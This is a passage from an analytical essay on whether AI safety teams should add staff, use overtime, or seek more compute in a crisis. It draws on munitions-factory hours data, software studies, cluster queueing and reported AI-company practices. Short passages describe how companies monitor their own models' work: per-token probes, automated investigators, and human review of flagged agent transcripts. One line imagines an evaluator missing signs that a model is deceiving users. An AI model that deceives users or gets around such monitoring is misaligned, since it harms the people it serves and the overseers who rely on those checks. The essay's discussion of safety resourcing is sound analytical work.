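Good records help newcomers learn without asking, and help the manager judge how much time is left. McConnell, also writing as a practitioner, thought that well-run projects could add people later because their documents and designs make training easier and the work simpler to divide. Jones was less hopeful, since documents go out of date as programmers discover what the system really has to do.

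People find staffing decisions hard even with good information. In *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, Bosley (1994) had about 50 graduate students manage a simulated version of a NASA project, setting the team's size every 40 working days. Some had a long hiring delay, some a long assimilation delay, some both and some neither. Those with both long delays deviated most, in percentage terms, from the best staffing level. The students weren't working managers, but their instructions gave the length of both delays, which the manager of a real late project usually has to guess.

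## The case for longer hours instead of more people

A manager who doubts that newcomers will help in time can ask the existing team to work longer instead. The team already knows its systems, so no one has to spend time training newcomers, redividing the work or coordinating more people. Longer hours also add output the same evening, while a newcomer may take weeks or months to contribute more work than they displace.

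In the earlier hypothetical team, every pair of people spends an hour together each week. Ten people on 40-hour weeks have 310 hours left for other work, and on 50-hour weeks they have 410. A team that kept to 40 hours would need 18 people to match that. Even if coordination took no time, the manager would need two or three fully trained recruits to replace the overtime.

These sums give the fiftieth hour of work in a week the same value as the fortieth. Whether overtime works better than hiring depends largely on how accurate that is.

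### Output and hours in British munitions factories

The most useful measurements are more than a century old. When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories making war materials, and weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common. In 1915 it set up the Health of Munition Workers Committee, whose investigators recorded how these hours affected health and output. The economist John Pencavel (2014) analysed their records with modern statistics in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

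His main data cover four groups of workers, 211 people in all, who made parts for shells at one large factory in 1916. The data include 122 weekly observations, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept exact counts of their output. The workers did not know that researchers would look at those counts.

Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above 49, each further hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. People who worked 70 hours produced about as much as people who worked 56. The table gives the output from Pencavel's fitted curve in "ordinary hours". One ordinary hour is what a worker produced in an hour when working fewer than 49 hours.

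| Hours worked in the week | Output in ordinary hours | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 49 | 49 | 1.0 |
| 55 | 53.7 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 55.7 | 0.2 |
| 63 | 56.0 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.1 | −0.5 |

On these figures, if ten people go from 40 hours a week to 60, their weekly output rises by about 157 ordinary hours of work, as much as nearly four extra colleagues who need no training would add. If the same ten then go from 60 hours to 70, their weekly output falls by about 15 ordinary hours. So how much overtime helps, if at all, depends on the hours the team already works.

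For the same total hours, output was also about 10% lower in weeks when people didn't take Sunday off. Pencavel calculated that 48 hours over six days produced 1.4% more than 70 hours over seven, but he seems to have counted the Sunday loss twice, by subtracting it from a curve that already included it. His estimates that separate the effect of hours from that of Sunday work put output about a tenth higher in the 70-hour week, a very small gain for 46% more hours.

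The exact peak is uncertain because few of the observations are above 63 hours. Other versions of the curve peak anywhere from 64 to 68 hours. Pencavel preferred the more cautious conclusion that output hardly responds to extra time above 60 hours. He also found no clear slowdown at long hours among 43 women doing what one investigator called the hardest job in shell-making, but this was a weak test because more than half of them worked 45 hours or less.

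### How far this carries over to research

Unlike cutting metal all day, AI research is neither heavy nor repetitive. Researchers who find their work absorbing may last longer than someone at a lathe, and they spend some of their hours waiting for experiments to finish. Pencavel's figures also leave out meals, interruptions and setting up, so someone who claims a 75-hour week at an AI company may be working no more than 63 hours by his measure.

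Other differences suggest that researchers would reach the limit sooner. A tired researcher may choose the wrong experiment or misread a result without anyone noticing for weeks, whereas a factory can count how many fewer shells a tired machinist makes. The munitions data probably understate fatigue, because they include only people well enough to work, many of whom were trying hard to help win a war.

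Pencavel thought fatigue would set in at different points for different jobs and people. The general pattern, in which hours are fully productive at first and later add little or nothing, probably applies to research, though the figures of 49 and 63 hours may not.

### Time pressure in software

Software researchers have mostly studied time pressure, or having less time than the work seems to need. It's an imperfect stand-in for overtime, because a team under pressure may work faster or skip some of the work instead of working longer.

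*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured results statistically, seven found that time pressure made development more efficient, two that it helped up to a point and then did harm, and two that it made development less efficient. Nine found that pressure lowered quality, and three found the opposite, but on weak evidence. Kuutila and colleagues concluded that small to medium pressure speeds up work and usually lowers its quality.

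*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time* (Nan and Harter, 2009) is one of the larger company studies. It used data from a technology firm with annual sales of about $25 billion, and Kuutila and colleagues give the sample as 66 projects. Nan and Harter separated budget pressure, when a project has too few paid hours, from schedule pressure, when it has too little calendar time. They expected each to shorten projects at first and lengthen them once it became severe. They found this pattern for budget pressure, but greater schedule pressure was associated with shorter projects, with no turning point.

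That looks encouraging for a manager with a fixed deadline, but an earlier paper, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), did find a turning point for schedule pressure. The 2009 projects may not have been under enough pressure to reach one. Company records can also omit unpaid work on evenings and weekends, which would make a hard-pressed team look more efficient than it was.

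The type of task seems to matter more than the average effect. In one experiment that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people testing software by hand under time pressure missed more faults but found more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers, working separately, could find about as many faults as unhurried ones with 59% less effort. This supports adding people to work that can be divided, provided someone removes the duplicates.

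Time pressure worked less well on tasks that required harder thinking. In another experiment, people writing database queries under pressure got fewer right and were no faster, apparently because they couldn't speed up. In a case study at a telecom company, time pressure was blamed for 40% of all faults, but for 70% of those in algorithms. Much safety research is closer to designing an algorithm than to working through a list of tests, so it probably gains less from time pressure than the averages suggest.

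### Errors and rework

Errors may start to rise before output falls. Pencavel cites a study of hospital nurses in which errors became significantly more likely on shifts longer than 12 hours and in weeks longer than 40 hours, which is well below the point where the munitions workers began to slow down. He also cites an analysis of more than 10,000 American workers, in which injury rates were 23% higher among those who worked at least 60 hours a week and 37% higher among those who worked at least 12 hours a day, after adjusting for several other differences. None of these people were researchers, but lapses of attention are a problem in any job that involves checking.

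Software teams tend to save time by skipping steps that catch errors. In the interviews and simulations that Kuutila and colleagues collected, programmers under pressure leave out code reviews, tests and documentation. Most simulations therefore assume that a tight schedule increases the total labour a project needs, since someone has to redo the bad work later. Studies of real projects more often find that total labour falls, possibly because the repairs come after the release, when researchers have stopped counting.

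Some products can be repaired after the deadline, but a safety team deciding whether a model is fit to release may not get that chance. If a tired evaluator misses a sign that the model is deceiving its users, the extra tests she ran that week won't make up for it.

### Two or three weeks, or several months

The munitions committee thought Sunday work raised output only for "quite short and isolated periods". In 1916 it recommended limits of 65 to 67 hours a week for men and 60 for women. In its final report two years later, after more evidence had come in, it called those hours too long and said factories could cut them without losing output.

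The best evidence on how quickly the gain from longer hours fades comes from the same factories. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) compared each week's output with the hours people had worked in the surrounding weeks. He argued that a long week leaves people too little time to recover, so their work suffers afterwards. If he's right, the harm can begin in the second week. Nobody seems to have measured this week by week among programmers or researchers, so any precise limit, such as three weeks, is a judgement.

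A short push can still be worthwhile, because it brings work forward. Suppose an engineer who normally works 45 hours a week works 60 for three weeks. On the munitions curve, she gains about 32 ordinary hours of output. If she then needs two weeks at 30 hours to recover, she loses 30 of those hours. The push adds almost nothing over the five weeks, but if the deadline was at the end of the third, the team had nearly all the benefit by then. A rested team might do somewhat better, since the munitions workers had worked long hours for much of the war.

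Longer hours only work if people recover afterwards. A study of office culture reviewed by Kuutila and colleagues found programmers working 80-hour weeks more and more often. They expected free time after the next deadline but mostly didn't get it. At a large software company, managers set aside time with no assigned tasks after several weeks of normal development, and teams kept to their schedules better. Another study found that software engineers' adrenaline rose before a deadline, while their cortisol, which the researchers used as a sign of exhaustion, rose after long busy stretches.

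A crunch period of six to eighteen months is far too long for one push of overtime. It might have room for several, with recovery between them, but only if the urgent problems are spaced out. If people worked overtime throughout, fatigue would start to offset the first few weeks' gain with most of a year still to go.

### Working hours at AI companies

Many people at the leading AI companies already work well beyond the hours at which the munitions workers slowed down. Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* that top researchers and executives at the biggest companies regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Several compared the work to war. Anthropic's Josh Batson told them the aim was to get through 20 years of scientific progress in two.

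More recent accounts are similar. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) relayed a BBC report from August, in which staff said that major pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic could last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week. A technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025 had worked at least 70 hours most weeks there, then 50 to 60 at a start-up, except just before a release. Neither company responded to the BBC.

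These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to reporters. They don't establish how much a typical employee works, and they don't separate safety staff from everyone else. According to Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025), the 100-hour weeks were limited to a small group of highly paid experts whom every company wants. But those experts are the people a safety team would most want to work longer in a crisis.

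Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity (Nolan, 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China's outlawed "996" work model*). That is close to the peak on Pencavel's curve, so it might get the most work out of each person. But it leaves almost no room to increase output with more hours. At 60 hours, one more hour produced a fifth as much as an ordinary hour, and at 63 it produced nothing.

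People already working 80 or 90 hours a week are beyond the range of Pencavel's data. Even if they spend much of that time waiting or reading messages, it's hard to see how they could add more hours. In a crisis, a company could at most ask them to work on something else, and it might get more done by sending some of them home to sleep. By contrast, a team that normally works 40 to 45 hours a week could add the equivalent of 11 to 16 ordinary hours per person each week for a few weeks.

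### Illness and departures

Teams can also lose people to long hours. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Business Insider, reports that Lilian Weng decided to leave her post at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company she co-founded, citing prolonged stress and poor health. She told colleagues she could no longer keep up the pace a start-up needs. She had been ill more often in the past seven months than at any other time in her life. The same article lists other executives who stepped back with chronic or infectious diseases, but those cases provide little evidence about overwork.

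Some of the strain has causes other than long hours. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사*, relayed a Financial Times report that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of mental strain. The report linked the strain to the burden of studying what AI might do to society. Shorter weeks might not relieve it, but a period of long hours would presumably make it worse.

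There are no good figures on how often overwork drives people out of AI companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, says the effects of long hours include more sick leave, lower productivity and more resignations, but gives no data. But it also says some young professionals can work this way for years.

Even a low rate of departures would matter. If ten people go from 49 hours a week to 60, their combined weekly output rises by about 67 ordinary hours according to the munitions curve, but one resignation takes away 56. The person who leaves also takes knowledge that the others relied on, and the replacement is a newcomer.

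### Tired experts are also the teachers

Overtime and hiring both draw on the same few people's time. Suppose a newcomer needs ten hours of an expert's time each week. An expert who works 45 hours can stay late to teach. The ten extra hours are worth nearly nine ordinary ones, so her own work hardly suffers. An expert who already works 60 hours gets nothing more done by working 70, so every hour she teaches comes out of her research, and she is tired when she teaches.

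In practice, she may not teach. Kuutila and colleagues found studies linking time pressure to less knowledge sharing and to programmers avoiding pair programming, in which two people work on the same code. When researchers surveyed people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. Newcomers learn a lot by working beside someone, having their work reviewed and reading the documentation, so a team under pressure loses much of its training without anyone deciding to cut it.

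The order of hiring and overtime therefore matters. A team that hires while its experts still work moderate hours can cover some of the training with overtime and save a short period of longer hours for the last few weeks before the deadline. If a team instead starts with months of overtime and hires only when that fails, its most exhausted people will have to train the recruits.

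## The case that compute and access are scarcer than people

Even a newcomer who needs no training may have little to do while she waits for processors to run her experiments, permission to use an unreleased model, or a staff member to operate an internal tool that outsiders can't use. If a safety team is short of these, a surge of new people mostly means more people waiting.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put the point about processors simply. Researchers think of ideas and need compute, or computing power, to test them, so more of either is of little use without enough of the other. Tadepalli used a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

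(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling the labour with the same compute then raises progress by 46%, so each person achieves about a quarter less than before. Labour here includes the work of AI agents, so ten recruits make less difference at a company whose agents already do much of the research. The exponents are assumptions about AI research in general, and safety work may depend more or less on compute.

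An Anthropic researcher told outside evaluators that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post. Ideas come partly from people, so the remark also gives some support to hiring.

### What different safety work needs

Alignment training tends to need the most compute, because each experiment trains a model. Researchers can try a method on a small model first, but they can't be sure it works on the largest models without training those too. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) also proposed training misaligned models to check that the company's methods would detect them, and each of these models requires another training run.

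Monitoring needs compute for as long as the model is working. In the system OpenAI described in August 2026, probes check the model at every token (fragment of text) it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for running the models it covers. The company said it would not bill customers for the extra cost (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

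Interpretability depends more on access. Anyone with suitable processors can study a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, but studying the internals of an unreleased model requires access from the company. Evaluations usually need permission to run the model. Sometimes that is enough, since asking a few hundred questions takes little compute, but having the model attempt hundreds of day-long hacking tasks takes a lot.

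Other work needs hardly any compute, such as designing tests, looking for gaps in a safety argument or reading records of what a model did. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for further checks, and that only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. Newcomers could read many more, but they would need permission because the transcripts show confidential research.

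Whether compute limits a surge depends heavily on which jobs the newcomers get, because compute costs vary widely between jobs. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face incident, though the true figure isn't public. By contrast, a newcomer who had a model check 5,000 transcripts of 10,000 tokens each would spend $500, at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. The lower estimate for the investigation would pay for 8,000 such jobs.

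### Waiting for a nearly full cluster

AI companies run experiments on clusters, large groups of processors that many people share. Processors are expensive, so companies want to keep them busy, but people have to wait when a cluster is nearly always busy.

The simplest model of a queue has one machine that runs jobs one at a time, in the order they arrive. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with mean S, so many are short and a few are long. Let u be the share of the machine's capacity in use and W the mean wait.

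A new job must wait for every job ahead of it, and each of those takes S on average. So W equals S times the mean number of jobs in the system, whether waiting or running. That number equals the rate at which jobs arrive times the mean time each one spends in the system, which is W + S. Since the arrival rate times S is u,

W = u × (W + S)

which rearranges to

W = S × u / (1 − u)

At 80% of capacity, the average wait is four times the length of an average job, and at 95% it is 19 times. The table applies this to a hypothetical cluster where each person's jobs use 1% of capacity and the average job takes two hours.

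| People using the cluster | Capacity in use | Mean wait in job-lengths | Mean wait in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 18 |
| 95 | 95% | 19 | 38 |
| 98 | 98% | 49 | 98 |
| 100 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Adding ten users to the cluster when it has 80 lengthens the average wait by ten hours, while adding three when it has 95 lengthens everyone's average wait by 60 hours. If the delays take 15 minutes from the eight-hour day of each of the 95 existing users, the team loses as much work as three fully productive newcomers could add. Brooks's arithmetic leaves out this loss, which occurs even if the newcomers need no training and never speak to anyone.

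The model exaggerates the problem in several ways. A real cluster runs many jobs at once, so a new job can start as soon as any of them ends. If the cluster can run ten jobs at once and the other assumptions stay the same, the mean wait at 95% of capacity falls from 19 job-lengths to about 1.7, though it still rises steeply as the cluster approaches 100%. Researchers can also analyse earlier results while they wait, or run smaller experiments when the queue is long.

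The formula also gives a long-run average. After three people join a cluster that is 95% full, the queue may take many months to reach its new average length, so a surge of a few weeks would do less harm than the table suggests.

On the other hand, a mixture of very long and very short jobs makes the average wait longer than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out priorities. If a company puts safety jobs at the front of the queue, safety staff hardly wait however full the cluster is, but if those jobs go to the back, the staff may wait even when the average wait is short. The same arithmetic applies to anything people share, including an expert's time for reviewing work.

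### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

The best-known dispute over compute for safety work is about priorities. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over those four years.

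The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's compute later increased tenfold, the promised 20% would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also said the compute was for the problem of superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on, so the Superalignment team could not be certain of getting all of it.

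The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it, moving the remaining staff of about 25 to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it had never received anything close to that share. One said nobody had told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

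OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but according to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. After resigning, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

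Tech Brew later reported, citing the New Yorker, that the team got only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Most of the sources for these accounts were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. But Leike spoke on the record, and Kahn's sources agreed that the team was short of computing power, though they disagreed about when the shortage began. Five linked the worst of it to the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, while another said the team had been short from the start.

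If these accounts are right, extra researchers would have made the shortage worse. Doubling a team of 25 would have halved each person's share of a compute budget that was already too small for the team's plans. But OpenAI owned or rented the processors the team needed, and its executives chose to use them for other things. Kahn's sources said that when Sutskever stopped taking part, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another person with his influence might have helped the team more than any number of junior recruits.

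### What companies gave safety in 2026

In a September 2026 analysis, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the compute for its AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-led research and development used about 12%.

The 6% is a share of one week's research compute, which excludes what Anthropic uses to serve customers. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. According to IT之家, the company pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the figure understates the effort that goes into it. A low share is therefore only weak evidence of a shortage. A better measure would be the number of useful safety experiments that Anthropic's researchers had ready but couldn't run.

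OpenAI's August statement gave no comparable share. OpenAI said it was continuing to invest "aggressively" in alignment research, but its only compute figure was the 20% overhead for monitoring. That compute runs a safeguard, so it isn't available for a newcomer's experiments.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt by outside evaluators to find a shortage across a whole company. METR tests AI models and assesses their risks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reported that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from speeding up further over the next year. According to Barlark, METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments. Tadepalli thought this was true because Anthropic can buy or reassign more.

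This counts against the idea that AI companies are running out of compute for research. It is weaker evidence about safety teams, since a company can have plenty of compute overall while one team has too little, as apparently happened at OpenAI.

### Permission and internal tools

Companies sometimes withdraw their own staff's access to a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI let some employees use an unreleased model built for long tasks, then paused access because the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. The company wrote new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before letting a limited group back in.

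The Hugging Face incident led to a wider shutdown. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models from running on its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, the company's forthcoming model, were still waiting for stronger security. OpenAI also reduced standing privileges, the permissions people have without asking each time. A newcomer who arrived in August would have needed more approvals than one who arrived in June, and the people giving those approvals would have been busier.

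Outside evaluators face tighter limits, but METR's study shows what they can do within them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or about 27 person-weeks. Anthropic gave them free use of its models, which they mostly used to analyse data, and METR took no payment. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, staffing and compute.

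Lorica noted that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR wrote that most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative had been redacted. The redactions limited what METR could publish, but not what its staff could learn.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. So a few outsiders produced a useful, if imprecise, result in 11 weeks without much compute. They were experienced evaluators, and they could answer the question largely from documents and interviews. A recruit hired to retrain a frontier model could do very little with documents, interviews and so little compute.

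The limit on access may loosen. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would still have to learn to use Anthropic's systems, and its staff would presumably have to teach them.

### Moving compute in an emergency

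Critics of this view reply that a company's leaders could give safety teams far more compute within days, but nobody can turn a newcomer into an expert that fast. On Anthropic's July figures, doubling the compute for safety would take about 6% of the compute from the rest of its research. That would annoy some people, but it would be a small sacrifice in an emergency.

OpenAI's slowdown gives the reply some support. The company paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems first. So its leaders could change priorities quickly once they were worried enough. But OpenAI did not say how much of the idle compute went to safety research, and it reported "substantial engineering work" and delays of weeks before many jobs could run again.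 In an emergency caused by a security failure, idle processors may be unsafe to use until experts secure them.

A company could also take the compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled both choices. Taking compute from customers does not change when more capable AI arrives, while taking it from capabilities research delays that arrival and gives safety researchers more time. Shifting compute from customers to safety early on cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51% in one scenario, and from 25% to 14% in another. These results depend on how much safety knowledge extra compute is assumed to produce. In practice, that amount depends on who is available to use the compute.

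Some proposals would move much more compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which research on capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% under an agreement to slow down. Serving customers takes 51% under the agreement. A safety team would then be unlikely to run short of processors, but it might not have enough good experiments to run on them.

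AI agents may be able to run many of those experiments. IT之家 reported that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was leading about 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Agents don't need months of ramp-up, so they could use newly available compute sooner than recruits could, and they would compete with recruits for it. That makes recruits more useful for work that needs human judgement and little compute, such as reading flagged transcripts, if the company gives them permission and somebody has time to show them what to look for.

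## How long newcomers take to become useful

The disagreement between Brooks and his critics starts with how long newcomers take to learn the work. Brooks assumed a month, which McConnell thought too long, while Abdel-Hamid and Madnick assumed 80 working days. Other researchers have measured the time, mostly among programmers, and the answer depends heavily on what "useful" means.

A newcomer can often make a first contribution, such as a small correction that the team accepts, within days or weeks. It takes longer to consistently complete as many ordinary tasks a month as an established colleague, and longer still before a manager can hand over a central task, one that much of the system or many colleagues depend on. On a safety team, a newcomer might begin by fixing an error in an evaluation script, then run the standard evaluations every week, and only much later decide which evaluations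 a new model has to pass.

### Routine tasks and central tasks

In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus studied how developers become fluent in a project, because outsourcing was delaying projects by bringing in many new people at once. The number of tasks a developer completed each month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium projects, but took up to 12 months to do so in a large one.

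Counting tasks gives a one-line correction the same weight as a difficult redesign. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, developers' output rose throughout the three years they measured. The tasks also became more central, judged by their importance to customers, the whole system, the team and future work. That rise was roughly linear, so a developer had made about a twelfth of the three-year gain after three months and a third after a year.

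Learning may not explain all of this. Managers give central tasks to people they have come to trust, and developers who stay for three years may be better than those who leave. But if a project is late because only two or three experts can do the critical work, newcomers could match their colleagues on routine tasks within the year and still be unable to take over that work.

### What a slow start costs

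Jones's break-even formula leaves out anything newcomers produce during training. To include it, suppose a newcomer's output rises linearly from zero to that of an established colleague over R months, and the deadline is D months away.

If the deadline comes before the climb ends, the newcomer's output has by then reached D/R of a colleague's. The average over the whole period is half of that, so the total is

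D × D / (2R)

months of a colleague's work. If the climb ends first, the total is D − R/2. The table compares a three-month climb, roughly what Zhou and Mockus found in the smaller projects, with the 12 months that the large one could take.

| Months until the deadline | Output with a three-month climb | Output with a 12-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 10.5 | 6.0 |

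These figures are in months of a colleague's work, before subtracting the expert time the newcomer uses. The faster learner produces four times as much as the slower one with three months left, but less than twice as much with a year left. Ramp-up time therefore matters most for the late additions that Brooks was writing about, and a newcomer who needs 12 months to ramp up is worth adding three months before a deadline only if they take up very little expert time.

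### New hires at Microsoft

In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires* (2015), Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues examined the records of eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Azure. They also surveyed developers who had been at the company for 6 to 13 months, and 411 replied.

The researchers timed how long new hires took to make their first check-in, meaning their first change to the main version of the product's code. They also timed how long the hires then took to match the median existing employee in number of check-ins, lines of code changed and files changed. New hires caught up on check-ins first and on files last, probably because changing many files requires a broader understanding of the system. Catching up on files took about twice as long as catching up on check-ins.

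Readers outside Microsoft cannot work out a schedule from these results, because Rastogi and colleagues kept the units of time confidential and gave each duration as a percentage of the longest one. Readers can tell who was faster than whom, but not whether the difference was a week or half a year.

New hires who made their first check-in early did not ramp up faster afterwards. The correlations between time to first check-in and ramp-up time after it ranged from −0.52 to +0.13 across groups and measures, and most were weakly negative. Ramp-up time was counted from the first check-in, so someone who checks in two weeks early and then takes as long as everyone else is still two weeks ahead. But a manager can't use an early first check-in to predict how fast the rest of the ramp-up will go.

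Early starts had better results in a later experiment at Microsoft. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes an organisation of about 4,000 developers that gave new hires a trivial first task. Their time to a first pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before merging, improved by 30%. Over their first 12 months, they also made 23% more pull requests than a control group. Interviews suggested that the task had got them to set up their tools and learn how the team worked.

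Both findings could be right. In the older records, a late first check-in may mean only that a capable person got a hard first task, whereas newcomers in the experiment were deliberately given an easy one. However, Houck and colleagues give few details of how they ran the comparison, and a count of pull requests can't show whether the extra ones mattered.

### Experienced hires and avoidable delays

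Experienced hires were no faster than graduates in the 2015 study. Those whose job titles implied earlier experience took about 20% longer to make a first check-in and about 22% longer to match their colleagues on files. All levels took about the same time to match their colleagues on the number of check-ins.

This supports treating even a senior recruit as a newcomer. But experienced hires may have been given harder tasks and spent more time on design, and counts of code don't capture either. Survey respondents in most of the groups also thought that already knowing the programming languages and tools had shortened their ramp-up. The study therefore gives managers little reason to prefer graduates, though it suggests that even a famous recruit may not be productive in the first week.

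Many delays had nothing to do with newcomers' ability. Of the 405 people who answered a question about poor documentation, 267 said it had delayed their first check-in. Missing permissions were a common cause of delay in all seven groups with survey replies. New hires also lost time setting up their computers and working with old code, and those without a mentor said they lost a lot of time. A company can deal with some of these problems before new hires arrive. Respondents said the most helpful colleagues were those who had recently learned the work themselves, so the most senior experts may not have to do all the teaching.

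Knowing the organisation beforehand seems to help at first. In a follow-up study, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) found that former interns and hires who worked close to the core development team started better than other hires. Their lead shrank over time but did not disappear. A project with a few months left benefits mainly from the early lead, which is a reason to look first for people who have worked with the team before.

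### AI tools and the tenth merged change

The studies by Zhou and Mockus and by Rastogi and colleagues date from before AI coding tools. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, has more recent figures on how long new hires take to get ten pull requests merged. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (2025) covered six multinational companies, where new hires who used AI every day took 49 days and those who didn't use it took 91. Reock reported in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (April 2026) that daily users in a sample of 400 companies averaged 33 days.

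The fall from 91 days to 33 doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the two figures come from different companies. Comparing 49 days with 91 is fairer, though the recruits who used AI most may also have been the most capable or best supported.

The time to a tenth merged change also measures activity, which can rise without any gain in understanding. After the tenth change, daily AI users in the 2025 data merged 1.3 changes a week, while non-users merged 0.65. At those rates, ten changes would take 54 days and 108 days, respectively. So the whole gap between the groups is about what we would expect if AI doubled the rate at which people finished changes but did not help them learn the system. Reock acknowledged that the measure does not cover the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well new hires understand the systems.

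However, some of the time saved is real ramp-up time. Microsoft's AI onboarding tool, FirstMate, automated setup and helped new hires find documents and navigate the code, which cut the time to a first pull request by 65%, according to Houck and colleagues. Microsoft's new hires had complained about these kinds of delay in 2015.

AI tools also raise the standard newcomers have to reach. DX's *Does tenure change how developers benefit from AI tools* found that recent hires who used AI daily merged more changes than long-serving developers who didn't use it. But it concluded that developers with deep knowledge of the product gain the most from AI. If that's right, newcomers can produce far more than they used to and still be as far behind their established colleagues as before.

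Evidence on whether AI speeds up experienced developers is hard to interpret. METR first found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers take 19% longer on their tasks. By early 2026 it thought AI was probably speeding them up, but could not say by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to take part in a study if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026).

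### Finishing a task without understanding the system

Experiments on unfamiliar code support the claim that AI gets people started sooner. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found that developers with AI assistants finished a task in 30.7% less time at the median, and that the assistants eased the initial setup. In *ChatGPT: Friend or Foe* (2026), Anderson, Vaz Pereira and colleagues asked ten students who had worked as junior developers to complete a feature in a 35,000-line system. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. The sample is too small to show much alone, but the result is consistent with the claim.

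In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested whether people also learn a system when they use AI to work on it, in a setting much like a newcomer's. Fifteen graduate students added a feature to an unfamiliar web application without AI, then a similar feature with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the task in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automatic tests, up from 4.2. Yet they scored 48% on questions about the code, compared with 52% without it. The small drop could be chance, but their scores should have gone up, because by then they had spent longer in the same application.

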